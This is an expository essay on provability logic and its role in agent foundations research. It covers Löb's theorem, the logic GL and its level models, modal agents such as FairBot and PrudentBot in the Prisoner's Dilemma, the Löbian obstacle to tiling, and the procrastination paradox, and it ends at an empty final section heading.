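# Is provability logic still worth learning for agent foundations research?

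## What provability logic is and what it takes to learn it

Provability logic is the branch of modal logic that describes what a formal mathematical theory can prove about its own proofs. From about 2012 to 2016 it was a main tool of agent foundations, the mathematical and conceptual study of what agents are, how they reason and when people can trust them. In *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, the reading list of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Soares included it among the subjects for newcomers to learn. Researchers have since turned mostly to probability, learning theory and theories of abstraction, so newcomers now have to decide how much provability logic to study, if any.

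Provability logic itself is small. Most of the effort of learning it goes into the underlying arithmetic, much of which a learner can skip.

### How arithmetic describes its own proofs

Peano Arithmetic (PA) is the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. Its axioms cover zero, the successor operation, addition, multiplication and induction. Its sentences are about numbers, but in 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how arithmetical sentences can also describe proofs. He gave every formula a code number, its Gödel number. A proof is a finite list of formulas, so it gets a number too, and checking whether a list of formulas is a correct proof is a mechanical task that arithmetic can describe. There is therefore an arithmetical formula Proof(p, x) that is true exactly when p codes a correct proof of the formula with number x. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* sets out the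 construction in full. "There is a p such that Proof(p, x)" then means that the formula with number x is provable. For any sentence φ, logicians write □φ, "box φ", for the arithmetical sentence that means "φ is provable in PA".

"PA proves φ" and □φ are different statements, though they are easy to confuse. "PA proves φ" is a claim about PA, made in ordinary mathematical English. □φ is a sentence in the language of PA, a very long statement about numbers that PA may prove, refute or leave open. Whenever PA proves φ, it also proves □φ, because a proof of φ exists and PA can verify it line by line.

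PA does not prove most implications of the form □φ → φ. This is surprising, because anyone who accepts the axioms of PA will also accept that whatever PA proves is true, and will therefore accept □φ → φ for every φ.

### The rules of GL and Löb's theorem

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about sentences equivalent to their own provability. Gödel had used a sentence equivalent to its own *un*provability, and had shown that PA does not prove it. Was the opposite kind of sentence provable or not? Martin Löb answered three years later, and on the way he isolated three facts about the box that carry most of the subject. For any sentences A and B:

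- Necessitation: if PA proves A, then PA proves □A.
- Distribution: PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- Iteration: PA proves □A → □□A.

Löb's theorem answers Henkin's question in general form. If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ. So PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ" only when φ is already a theorem.

The proof needs one outside result, the diagonal lemma. It says that for any property arithmetic can express, there is a sentence ψ that PA proves equivalent to "ψ has this property". Quines, programs that print their own source code, use the same trick. Given the lemma, the proof takes six steps.

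1. Suppose PA proves □φ → φ. By the diagonal lemma, choose ψ so that PA proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ).
2. PA therefore proves ψ → (□ψ → φ). Necessitation puts a box around this whole implication, and two uses of distribution turn it into □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
3. Iteration gives □ψ → □□ψ, so PA proves □ψ → □φ.
4. By the supposition PA also proves □φ → φ, so PA proves □ψ → φ.
5. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, by the choice of ψ. So PA proves ψ.
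6. By necessitation PA proves □ψ, and step 4 then gives φ.

No single line is hard. The strangeness is all in the choice of ψ, which amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then φ".

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem drops out at once. Write ⊥ for a fixed contradiction, such as 0 = 1, and put ⊥ for φ. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is the same as ¬□⊥, which means "PA proves no contradiction", that is, "PA is consistent". Löb's theorem now reads: if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves a contradiction. (The same fact stops a program that acts on proofs from endorsing in advance everything that an equal successor will prove, and this is the root of the problem that agent foundations researchers call tiling.)

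If PA is consistent, then PA plus the axiom □⊥ is also consistent, even though □⊥ means that PA is inconsistent. This is possible because the axioms of PA hold both for the natural numbers and in structures with additional, infinitely large "numbers". In some of these structures, one of the additional elements passes the formal test for coding a proof of 0 = 1, though no real proof corresponds to it. The axioms do not rule out such structures, which is one way to see why PA cannot prove □φ → φ for every φ.

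GL, whose letters stand for Gödel and Löb, keeps the box and drops the arithmetic. Its formulas contain letters p, q and so on, the usual connectives, ⊥, its opposite ⊤ ("true"), and □. Its axioms are all the tautologies of ordinary propositional logic, the distribution principle, and Löb's theorem in boxed form:

□(□A → A) → □A

GL has two rules: from A and A → B infer B, and from a theorem A infer □A. Iteration, □A → □□A, needs no separate axiom because it follows from the Löb axiom with A ∧ □A in place of A. GL lacks the principle □A → A, unlike the usual logics of knowledge, where whatever a person knows is true. Adding this principle would make GL inconsistent. □⊥ → ⊥ would be a theorem, so the second rule would give □(□⊥ → ⊥), the Löb axiom would give □⊥, and ⊥ would follow.

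### Calculating with levels

Deriving theorems from these axioms by hand is slow, and Kripke models offer a much quicker method. The simplest models are finite chains of levels, numbered from 0 upwards. Each letter is true or false at each level, and the ordinary connectives work level by level. □φ holds at a level exactly when φ holds at every lower level. Level 0 has no levels below it, so every boxed formula holds there, even □⊥.

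| Formula | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⊥ | false | false | false | false |
| □⊥ | true | false | false | false |
| □□⊥ | true | true | false | false |
| ¬□⊥ | false | true | true | true |
| □¬□⊥ | true | false | false | false |

The rows for □⊥ and □¬□⊥ are identical. In arithmetic, this means that "PA proves its own consistency" is equivalent to "PA is inconsistent", so we can derive the second incompleteness theorem by filling in a table.

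The Löb axiom is also easy to verify on a chain. Suppose □A fails at some level. Then A fails at some lower level, so there is a lowest level m where A fails. A holds at every level below m, so □A is true at m while A is false, and □A → A fails there. Since m is below the starting level, □(□A → A) fails at the starting level, and the axiom holds there. The argument needs a lowest level where A fails, which is why the models must not descend forever.

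Formulas that contain letters can require branching trees instead of a single chain, but the clause for the box stays the same. Krister Segerberg proved in 1971 that GL proves exactly the formulas that hold at every point of every finite tree of this kind. GL is therefore decidable, which means a computer can always determine whether GL proves a formula by searching the trees up to a bounded depth. The search is slow in the worst case (the problem is PSPACE-complete, as it is for several other well-known modal logics). According to *A primer on provability logic*, a forum post for people working on MIRI's decision theory problems, this has mattered little in practice. Two of their colleagues wrote a program that works out what two modal agents (programs whose decision rules are formulas of GL) do to each other, and it ran fast enough to check every example in the paper on those agents.

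So far the levels concern only GL. Robert Solovay connected them to PA in 1976. His theorem states that GL proves a formula if and only if PA proves every sentence obtained by replacing the formula's letters with arithmetical sentences and reading the box as "PA proves". The easy half is that everything GL proves about provability in PA is correct. The hard half is that GL proves every general law about provability that PA can prove and that can be written with letters, connectives and boxes.

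By Solovay's theorem, the tables can show what PA cannot prove, since if a formula fails on a tree, PA cannot prove some instance of it. For example, if p is true at level 0 and false at level 1, both halves of □p ∨ □¬p fail at level 2. There must therefore be an arithmetical sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes, which is incompleteness again, without anyone having built the sentence by hand. Conclusions also carry over from PA to GL. According to the primer, nobody needs to memorise the axioms of GL, because one can argue informally about what PA proves and apply the conclusion to GL.

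The chain also separates truth from provability for sentences without letters. The value of such a sentence stops changing above some level. If PA proves only truths, this final value is the sentence's actual truth value. PA proves the sentence only if it holds at every level, including 0. The sentence ¬□⊥ is false at level 0 and true from level 1 upwards, so it is true but PA does not prove it.

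The theorem covers many theories besides PA, so the choice of PA matters little, but it does not extend to formulas with "for all" and "there is". Valery Vardanyan proved in 1986 that no reasonable system of axioms captures the laws of provability in that richer language. The box also does not show how long a proof is, and analyzing programs that must halt requires a separate, bounded version of Löb's theorem.

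### Sentences that refer to themselves

The fixed-point theorem is the part of GL that agent foundations used most directly. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin found it independently in 1975. If a formula A(p) contains the letter p only inside boxes, then there is a formula B without p such that GL proves B ↔ A(B), and any two such formulas are provably equivalent. A self-referential definition of this kind therefore has exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence, and an algorithm can find it.

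The theorem holds because, when p occurs only inside boxes, the value of A(p) at a level depends only on the values of p at lower levels. Every box is true at level 0, which fixes the value of p there, and the value at each higher level follows from those below it. Without the restriction to boxes the theorem would fail, since p ↔ ¬p has no solution and every sentence solves p ↔ p.

Henkin's sentence is p ↔ □p. At level 0, □p is true, so p is true. At level 1, p is true at every lower level, so □p is true and p is too. The same reasoning applies at every higher level. The solution is therefore ⊤, which means that a sentence equivalent to its own provability is a theorem. This also follows directly from Löb's theorem.

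Gödel's sentence p satisfies p ↔ ¬□p. At level 0, □p is true, so p is false. At every higher level, □p is false because p fails at level 0, so p is true. This pattern, false at 0 and true afterwards, matches the table's row for ¬□⊥. Gödel's self-referential sentence is therefore equivalent to the statement that PA is consistent.

Consider a sentence equivalent to its own refutability, p ↔ □¬p. It is true at level 0. At level 1, □¬p is false because ¬p failed at level 0, so p is false, and it stays false at every higher level. These values match the row for □⊥, so the sentence is equivalent to the inconsistency of PA. If PA is consistent, the sentence is false, but PA cannot refute it. This does not create a liar paradox, because provability in PA is a precise arithmetical notion distinct from truth, and "refutable" therefore does not mean "false".

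The primer extends the theorem to systems of several letters. Each letter can depend on boxed statements about itself and the others, and the system still has one solution up to provable equivalence. A reply beneath the post proves this by induction, eliminating one letter at a time. Analyzing modal agents requires this form because each program's choice refers to the other's.

### Three depths of study and what they cost

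This report divides the study of provability logic into acquaintance, working knowledge and deep training. Textbooks and syllabuses don't sort the subject by how much of it a person might want to learn, so these levels are the report's own, and several of the hours given for them are estimates.

Acquaintance means knowing the difference between "PA proves φ" and □φ, being able to state Löb's theorem, having followed its proof once, and knowing one use of it. *Learning plan for "Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2024) is a good example of aims at this level. The learner wants to understand the diagonal lemma and Löb's theorem, write out two modal agents in pseudocode, and find out why an argument that proves cooperation does not also prove defection. The history section and the short proof of Löb's theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cover the logic, and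 the plan also points to an illustrated guide to the theorem by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder.

The only published time estimate for this depth is old and generous. In October 2010 the forum user cousin_it, in *Math prerequisites for understanding LW stuff*, listed four skills for joining decision theory discussions on the forum LessWrong: finding equilibria in small games, solving variants of the Monty Hall problem, writing a quine, and solving the puzzle at the end of Yudkowsky's guide. cousin_it estimated that this would take a few days for someone who has studied mathematics and a few weeks for someone who has not. A commenter thought this was optimistic, and that really understanding Löb's theorem required working through a proper logic text first. cousin_it replied that the hard part was learning to think rigorously, and that the logic puzzle was not much harder than the quine.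 Another reply mentions someone who learned logic from the free text *Gödel Without Tears* in a couple of weeks. The two sides may have had different learners in mind. Ten to twenty hours seems a fair estimate for the logic alone if the learner is already comfortable with proofs. Someone who has never written a proof could need several times that, mostly to learn skills that have little to do with provability.

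Working knowledge of GL means being able to express a self-referential problem using boxes, find the fixed point, check a formula against levels or trees, and interpret the answer as a claim about PA. It includes knowing the statement of Solovay's theorem, but not the proof. The primer is the shortest text written for this purpose, and it refers readers to the Stanford entry and Per Lindström's 43-page introduction from 1996. Learners who want exercises can use the chapters on GL and its models in the standard textbook, Boolos's *The Logic of Provability* (1995). In a review quoted on the publisher's page for the book, Vann McGee praises Boolos for breaking tricky arguments into many small steps.

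Deep training means learning the whole of that book's central argument, including the proofs about arithmetic. Utrecht University's *The Logic of Provability* (2002), a course that followed Boolos closely, took six teaching weeks, with two lectures and homework each week and an exam at the end. The students began with formal proofs inside PA, including a nearly complete derivation of 2 + 2 = 4. They used the Chinese remainder theorem to code finite sequences as single numbers, so that PA could describe formulas and proofs. They showed that PA proves every true sentence of a certain simple existential form, and then learned how PA can prove that fact about itself. Next came the diagonal lemma, the incompleteness theorem, Löb's theorem and the completeness of GL for its models. Solovay's proof took up much of the last three lectures. The following year's version, Utrecht University's *The Logic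 of Provability and Interpretability* (2003), took about seven weeks to cover the same material.

Neither course page gives a credit value, so the hours have to be estimated. Six or seven weeks at half of a student's working time, say twenty hours a week, make 120 to 140 hours. A similar present-day master's course, the University of Gothenburg's *Advanced topics in proof theory*, is worth 7.5 European credits. The *ECTS Users' Guide* (2015) equates one credit with 25 to 30 hours of work, which gives roughly 190 to 225 hours. Deep training therefore seems to take about 120 to 225 hours, after a first serious course in logic. The University of Gothenburg's *Logical theory*, which reaches Gödel's theorems and basic recursion theory, is worth 15 credits, or another 375 to 450 hours for someone starting from nothing. Self-taught readers can also get that background from books such as *Logic,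 Computability, and Incompleteness*, a free online textbook with a chapter that runs from the second incompleteness theorem through Löb's theorem to the logic of provability.

A reasonable guess is that someone comfortable with proofs needs 30 to 60 hours to reach working knowledge, including the time spent reaching acquaintance. This is based on the Utrecht timetable. By a loose count, modal logic took about a third of the lectures in 2002, and a third of 120 to 225 hours is 40 to 75. The guess is lower because it assumes the learner skips the completeness proofs. No source confirms it, and it could be off by a factor of two.

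People can sometimes produce research before finishing the full course of study. Andrew Critch, who proved a bounded version of Löb's theorem, recalls in *Open technical problem* that his journal paper took three months. He had never worked in provability logic before, and warns that getting used to its standard machinery "can take a bit of time". This is one mathematician's recollection, so it isn't a reliable guide for a beginner. Three months of full-time work would be around 500 hours, more than the estimate above for deep training, but that time also produced a published theorem.

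## What the logic did for proof-based agents

MIRI's researchers needed provability logic because they modelled agents as programs that choose actions by searching for proofs about themselves, their environment or other programs. These proof-based agents have to handle proofs about proofs, because other programs and the agents' own later versions may be searching for proofs too. In April 2013 MIRI held a workshop on two problems of this kind. One was whether programs that can read each other's source code can cooperate, which Löb's theorem makes possible. The other was whether a program can approve of a successor that reasons as it does, which the same theorem blocks.

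### Cooperation between programs that read each other

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The standard analysis of a single round therefore recommends defection. The game changes if the players are programs that receive each other's source code before they move.

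In the 1980s R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each described a program that cooperates exactly when its opponent's source code is identical to its own. Two copies of it cooperate, and nobody can exploit it. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call it CliqueBot and point out that it is brittle, since two CliqueBots that number formulas differently would defect against each other even though they follow the same rule. A list of approved opponents would help a little, but somebody would have to work out in advance which programs belong on it. Simulating the opponent looks more promising, but two agents that do this never choose a move, because each runs the other, which runs the first.

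Barasz and colleagues replaced running the opponent with proving something about it. Write X(Y) for the arithmetical sentence "program X cooperates with program Y". Their four main agents are then short formulas:

- CooperateBot always cooperates: CB(X) ↔ ⊤.
- DefectBot always defects: DB(X) ↔ ⊥.
- FairBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it: FB(X) ↔ □X(FB).
- PrudentBot makes the same demand and adds a test of how the opponent treats DefectBot: PB(X) ↔ □X(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DB)).

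PrudentBot also checks whether PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent (¬□⊥) proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues call this theory PA+1. PA+2 adds to PA+1 the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on.

All four are modal agents. In a modal agent's formula, every mention of the opponent's behaviour must appear inside a box. The formula may also refer to how the opponent treats simpler modal agents, as PrudentBot's formula refers to how the opponent treats DefectBot. A modal agent treats any two opponents alike if PA proves that they behave alike. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because its choice depends on the text of the opponent's program.

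FairBot cooperates only when PA proves that the opponent cooperates, so if PA proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues call such an agent unexploitable, and PrudentBot is unexploitable for the same reason.

It is much less obvious what FairBot does against another FairBot. Each cooperates if it can prove that the other does, and mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem to fit the rule. Vladimir Slepnev first proved, in an unpublished draft, that they cooperate. Let A stand for "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B for the reverse. The proof runs as follows:

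1. By the two programs' definitions, PA proves □A → B and □B → A.
2. So PA proves that if A and B are both provable, then A and B are both true.
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B, and PA can verify this too. So PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B.

Since PA proves that both cooperate, both programs find the proof and cooperate. They don't need to share any code, or even use the same theory, provided that each theory proves everything PA proves. According to Barasz and colleagues, a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA plus "PA is inconsistent" still cooperates with one that uses PA plus "PA is consistent", although the two theories contradict each other.

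The pair is also stable, because neither player can do better by replacing FairBot with another program. Against FairBot, a program that defects gets defection in return, which is worse than mutual cooperation, and a program that cooperates can get no more than mutual cooperation. An appendix to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) still derives FairBot's cooperation with itself from Löb's theorem.

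### Four matches, worked out level by level

Löb's theorem shows that FairBot cooperates with itself, but finding a new argument for every pair of agents would be slow. The chain of levels replaces that search with a calculation that starts at level 0, where every boxed statement is true, and works upwards until the truth values stop changing.

When FairBot plays against FairBot, the equations are A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A. At level 0 both boxes are true, so A and B are true. At level 1 both boxes are true again, because A and B are true at level 0. The same holds at every level, so both programs cooperate.

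**FairBot against DefectBot.** DefectBot's cooperation is ⊥, which is false at every level, so FairBot's equation is FB(DB) ↔ □⊥. □⊥ is true at level 0, because there are no levels below it, and false from level 1 upwards, so FairBot defects.

**PrudentBot against FairBot.** PrudentBot's test uses the result of the previous match. FB(DB) is false from level 1 upwards, and ¬□⊥ is false at level 0, so the implication ¬□⊥ → ¬FB(DB) holds at every level. The box around it is therefore also true at every level, and FairBot passes the test. The remaining equations, PB(FB) ↔ □FB(PB) and FB(PB) ↔ □PB(FB), are the same as in the match between two FairBots, so the outcome is again mutual cooperation.

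**PrudentBot against CooperateBot.** CooperateBot cooperates with PrudentBot, so PrudentBot's move depends only on the test □(¬□⊥ → ¬CB(DB)). CB(DB) is true at every level, since CooperateBot cooperates even with DefectBot. The implication inside the box is therefore true at level 0, where ¬□⊥ is false, and false from level 1 on. The boxed formula is true at level 0, still true at level 1 because the implication holds at level 0, and false from level 2 on, so PrudentBot defects.

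| Sentence | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot cooperates with FairBot | true | true | true | true | cooperates |
| FairBot cooperates with DefectBot | true | false | false | false | defects |
| PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot | true | true | true | true | cooperates |
| FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot | true | true | true | true | cooperates |
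| PrudentBot cooperates with CooperateBot | true | true | false | false | defects |

Each program moves once, and only the settled value describes that move, so the levels are not rounds of play. FairBot never cooperates with DefectBot, even though its value at the lowest level is cooperation. The lower levels matter for provability, because PA+n proves one of these sentences exactly when it is true at level n and at every level above. PA therefore cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, but PA+1 can. Proving that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot requires PA+2. Barasz and colleagues reach the same two conclusions by reasoning about the theories directly.

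The levels also explain why the argument that FairBots cooperate with each other can't be adapted to prove that they defect, which puzzles many learners. The adapted argument would need PA to prove "if PA proves that FairBot defects, then FairBot defects". But FairBot acts on proofs of cooperation. A proof of defection would stop it from cooperating only if PA had no proof of cooperation as well, and PA cannot rule out having both proofs without proving its own consistency. At level 0, "PA proves that FairBot defects" is true and "FairBot defects" is false, so the implication fails there. The result depends on which action the program takes when it finds a proof. By Löb's theorem, a program that defects if it can prove that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates, would defect against a copy of itself.

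PrudentBot needs PA+1 to cooperate with FairBot or with a copy of itself. If its test instead required a proof in PA, □¬X(DB), the condition would be true against FairBot at level 0 and false from level 1 upwards, since PA cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. The altered PrudentBot would then defect from level 1 and FairBot from level 2. Two copies of the altered program would fail to cooperate for the same reason. This small change in the proof system turns mutual cooperation into mutual defection, which would be hard to notice by intuition alone.

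### How much work a match takes

Barasz and colleagues show that an algorithm relying on the fixed-point theorem can determine how any two modal agents act toward each other. They claim only that the algorithm exists, but a bound on the computation it needs follows from how the levels behave.

Once a box is false at one level, it stays false at every higher level. The values at each level depend only on the boxes there, and those depend only on the level below, so if two neighbouring levels agree on every box, nothing changes from then on. A match that involves n different boxed formulas, including those from side matches such as FairBot against DefectBot, can therefore change at most n times and settles by level n. PrudentBot against CooperateBot involves three boxed formulas and settles at level 2. The slow worst case for GL in general comes from formulas with open letters, and a match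 between two specified agents has none.

The main practical attraction of the logic was that it reduced an apparent infinite regress, with each program reasoning about the other's reasoning, to a table of a few columns. This speeds up only the analyst's work. The agents themselves still search for proofs in PA, and those searches could be impractically long.

### Why no modal agent is best

FairBot's weakness is that it cooperates with CooperateBot, even though it would lose nothing by defecting. Barasz and colleagues use a deliberately silly example to answer readers who may see this as decency. Someone with a cold can stay at home or go out and infect their friends, and would prefer to stay at home. The virus could mutate and put the person in hospital, with a small chance of a wider outbreak, but almost certainly will not. Formally, the two are in a Prisoner's Dilemma and the virus is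 a CooperateBot, but nobody would infect their friends to repay the virus for not mutating. Many things can be described as players in this way, so an agent should be able to tell which of them respond to its choices.

PrudentBot distinguishes CooperateBot from FairBot by checking how each treats a third agent. Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent needs some check of this kind to cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. Suppose the agent's formula φ mentions only how the opponent treats the agent itself. Against CooperateBot, the input to φ is ⊤. Against FairBot, the input is "PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot". If PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, it also proves this input, so φ has the same value as for ⊤. The agent therefore cooperates with CooperateBot too.

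The obvious next step was to find the best modal agent, but the paper reports mostly obstacles. If two modal agents behave differently towards some modal opponent, then some third modal agent cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that PA proves to cooperate with DefectBot. It therefore defects against FairBot and PrudentBot, because they defect against DefectBot, which most people would call sensible. An agent has to cooperate with DefectBot to get TrollBot's cooperation, so no agent can do best against every opponent.

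Modal agents can also fail to cooperate with opponents that are slow to respond. WaitFairBot comes in versions numbered by K. Its cooperation is false at levels 0 to K whatever the opponent does, and it responds to proofs of cooperation only above level K. When FairBot meets the K = 3 version, WaitFairBot's cooperation is false at level 0, so FairBot's is false from level 1 upwards. By level 4, when WaitFairBot could respond, FairBot's cooperation is already false, so both defect. Barasz and colleagues state that every modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails in this way once K is large enough, though they only outline the proof.

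*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that PrudentBot is still good enough for the opponents an agent might plausibly meet, because nobody should expect a TrollBot to arise naturally. This seems sensible, but the paper acknowledges that it has no formal version of the argument.

### Why a program cannot vouch for its equal

Löb's theorem helps two FairBots because each needs to prove only one fact about the other. A program that builds or becomes a successor needs to prove much more, since it has to approve in advance of whatever the successor will later decide. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent tiles if it can approve of a successor that reasons as it does, so that the pattern can repeat from one generation to the next. According to the announcement, *Tiling Agents for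 Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the two did the original research and refined it at MIRI's workshops of November 2012 and April 2013.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives a compact version of the problem. It describes an agent with a safe default action, such as doing nothing, and a clever component that nobody fully trusts. The component may suggest another action, but it must supply a proof, in some theory T, that the suggestion has at least as much expected utility as the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action if the proof is valid, or the default if it isn't. Anyone who believes the theorems of T can conclude that this agent does at least as well as the default.

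Now let the suggested action be to hand over to a successor of the same design, which checks proofs in a theory T′. Grant that the successor's default is at least as good as the original agent's default. The agent then has to prove that the successor will do at least as well as its own default:

1. By reading the successor's code, the agent can prove in T that the successor will either take its default action or take some action a for which it has a proof in T′.
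2. Call the sentence that the successor will have proved φ: "a is at least as good as the default". When the successor acts on a proof, T therefore yields □φ, where the box now means provability in T′.
3. The agent needs φ itself, because it cares about whether the action is good and not about whether a proof exists. So T must prove □φ → φ.
4. The agent does not know what the successor will observe or which action its proofs will favour. T must therefore prove □φ → φ for every possible observation and action.

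Suppose the successor is the agent's equal, so that T′ is T. By Löb's theorem, whenever T proves □φ → φ, it already proves φ. So if T proved this implication for every claim that an action is at least as good as the default given some observation, it would prove all of those claims. T would then prove that the default is the worst possible policy, which a sensible theory doesn't prove. If T proved the implication for all sentences, including ⊥, it would prove its own consistency and so be inconsistent. This is the Löbian obstacle. The agent can't consistently prove by this route that its successor is as trustworthy as itself, even though a person can see that it is.

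Adding the missing trust as an axiom does not help. The diagonal lemma allows a theory T to have axioms about T itself, so T can include □φ → φ, where □ means provability in T. Fallenstein and Soares show that the approval then goes through as intended, but T is inconsistent.

A more cautious repair would let the agent act on anything it can prove on the assumption that T is consistent, but the same obstacle then arises for a stronger theory. Acting on such proofs is the same as acting on proofs in T plus "T is consistent". An equal successor would use that stronger theory too, and the agent would have to trust it.

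The obstacle also affects earlier designs. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a program that rewrites its own code once it finds a proof that the rewrite is useful. Fallenstein and Soares argue that it cannot approve a rewrite into another Gödel machine with the same theory. They also find that it cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is. If it rejects a rewrite, it remains a Gödel machine, and it cannot prove that its own theory is consistent. For all it can prove, the machine it would remain might be inconsistent, and an inconsistent machine could "verify" any policy, which might by luck be the best one.

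This derivation uses much less logic than the matches did. A reader acquainted with provability logic can follow it without trees, fixed points or calculation in GL.

### Weaker successors

A theory can imply, without contradiction, that a weaker theory's theorems are true. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss a sequence of theories that begins with ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, as T₀. T₁ contains everything in T₀ plus the axioms "if T₀ proves φ, then φ" for every φ, and T₂ contains the corresponding axioms about T₁. An agent that uses T₇ can approve of a successor that uses T₆, which can approve of one that uses T₅.

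This chain allows seven rewrites, because the successor that uses T₀ has no weaker theory in the chain to give its own successor. In this model, even an agent that leaves its code unchanged uses up a step when it continues, because it must justify leaving the next decision to its future self.

A designer could start at T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ instead of T₇ with little loss of credibility, because anyone who accepts one standard further assumption about infinite sets can show that every theory on the ladder is consistent. A long enough ladder might suffice for a machine with a known, limited number of decisions ahead. But each successor can prove less than its parent, the reverse of what self-improvement is meant to achieve, and the designer has to choose the number of generations at the start. Fallenstein and Soares call the solution unsatisfactory and value it mainly as a pointer to better ones.

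### The procrastination paradox

Yudkowsky's procrastination paradox shows how trying to overcome the Löbian obstacle by giving agents more trust in their successors can go wrong. An agent wants a button to be pressed and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing it faces the same choice at the next step. The agent reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will be pressed later. Because it trusts its own future proofs, it concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it waits. It reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button.

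In Fallenstein and Soares's model, the agent presses the button unless it can prove that waiting is at least as good. An agent whose theory proves its own soundness can prove this at every step. The Löbian obstacle prevents an agent that uses plain ZFC from proving it, so that agent presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the obstacle is how ZFC avoids the paradox. A good solution to tiling has to remove the obstacle without reintroducing the paradox.

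The paradox can arise even when no theory refers to itself. Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* reports a theorem of Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about an endless series of theories. If each theory extends PA and proves that the next is sound, then all of them have only nonstandard models, which contain infinitely large "numbers", and are false of the ordinary natural numbers. This is a problem for tiling, for which such a series looks ideal because no theory vouches for itself and the series never runs out. In the button example, such theories can prove that somebody presses the button at some time, but that "time" lies beyond every ordinary number of steps.

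A fair objection is that real agents have deadlines. If there is a known last step, the agent at that step cannot leave the task to a later agent, so the reasoning that led to endless delay ends there. This answers the example as stated and may well be enough for many practical designs. It is less reassuring for an agent meant to run indefinitely and maintain itself, which is the kind this research was about.

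The best positive result of this line is Fallenstein's infinite series of *sound* theories, in which each theory proves that the next is right about a restricted class of claims. These claims have the form "for every number, such-and-such holds", where a computer can check each case. "At no time does the machine destroy the world" has this form if a computer can simulate the environment. If such a claim is false, a long enough calculation will find the failure. "Somebody eventually presses the button" does not have this form, and if it is false, no finite amount of watching will show that it is. The restricted class therefore includes many claims about safety but excludes the kind of claim that causes the paradox.

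Fallenstein and Soares adapt this result to agents that compare total utility over time. These agents discount the future, so the utility still to come shrinks towards zero. If a suggested plan does worse than the default, then by some finite date the default has already collected more utility than the plan could ever reach, even with the highest possible utility at every later step. The claim that the plan does at least as well as the default therefore has the form that the restricted trust covers, and agents of this kind can approve an unlimited sequence of rewrites. GL alone is not enough to find results like this. A researcher also needs to know about nonstandard models and the classification of arithmetical sentences, which belong to deep training.

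### How far the results reach

The cooperation problem has a satisfying answer within its model. Programs written by different people, in different languages and with somewhat different theories, can cooperate in a single round and remain unexploitable, and the outcome of each match can be calculated. Barasz and colleagues leave several related problems open. In games with more than one attractive outcome, two agents like FairBot only turn the original game into a bargaining problem, and the logic does not determine how they should settle it. With three players, it is unclear how agents that can read each other's code would divide a prize that any majority can award.

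Research on tiling produced only partial solutions. Agents can approve weaker successors for a limited time, or equally capable successors without limit but only for a restricted class of claims. Fallenstein and Soares end their paper without a fully satisfying solution. Attempts to build this kind of self-trust into working software also made little progress. A reviewer for the funder Open Philanthropy examined a later project that used HOL, a system for writing machine-checked proofs. The project had formalised a proof system inside HOL, but apparently not the proof-checking program that a self-updating program would need.

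Both lines of work depend on strong idealisations. The agents can search through all proofs, however long. Some versions halt, but Barasz and colleagues concede that even these might need intractably long computations. They say the most artificial feature of their setup is the perfectly reliable exchange of source code. A commenter on co-author LaVictoire's forum announcement similarly argued that most real cooperation depends on kinship, repeated dealings or reputation, and that strangers rarely have reliable access to each other's code. Barasz and colleagues claim to have shown that a better decision theory is possible, not that it is practical.

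The agents also never have to form or revise beliefs from evidence. A modal agent starts with a complete and exact description of its opponent. The agent in the tiling model starts with a mathematical definition of the expected utility of every action, which contains its whole picture of the world. For most people who build or study AI systems, this lack of learning is probably the hardest idealisation to accept.

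Fallenstein and Soares agree that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they defend it as a natural tool for reasoning about source code when a machine needs very high confidence in some property of its next version. They also expect similar difficulties in models without proofs, and they have one good example, a system that Paul Christiano and others designed to escape the Löbian obstacle by replacing proofs with probabilities. Fallenstein showed that this system suffers from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

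That example shows that agents who reason with probabilities can still trust too much, but it does not show that they still face the Löbian obstacle. Armstrong observed in 2013 that such agents do not face it, though he had no positive tiling result. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches such results for agents that maximise expected utility. The obstacle seems to depend on requiring an agent to *prove* that its successor's actions are good before approving them, so the procrastination paradox is better evidence than the obstacle of a problem that other models share.

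## Where the research went and what mathematics it uses

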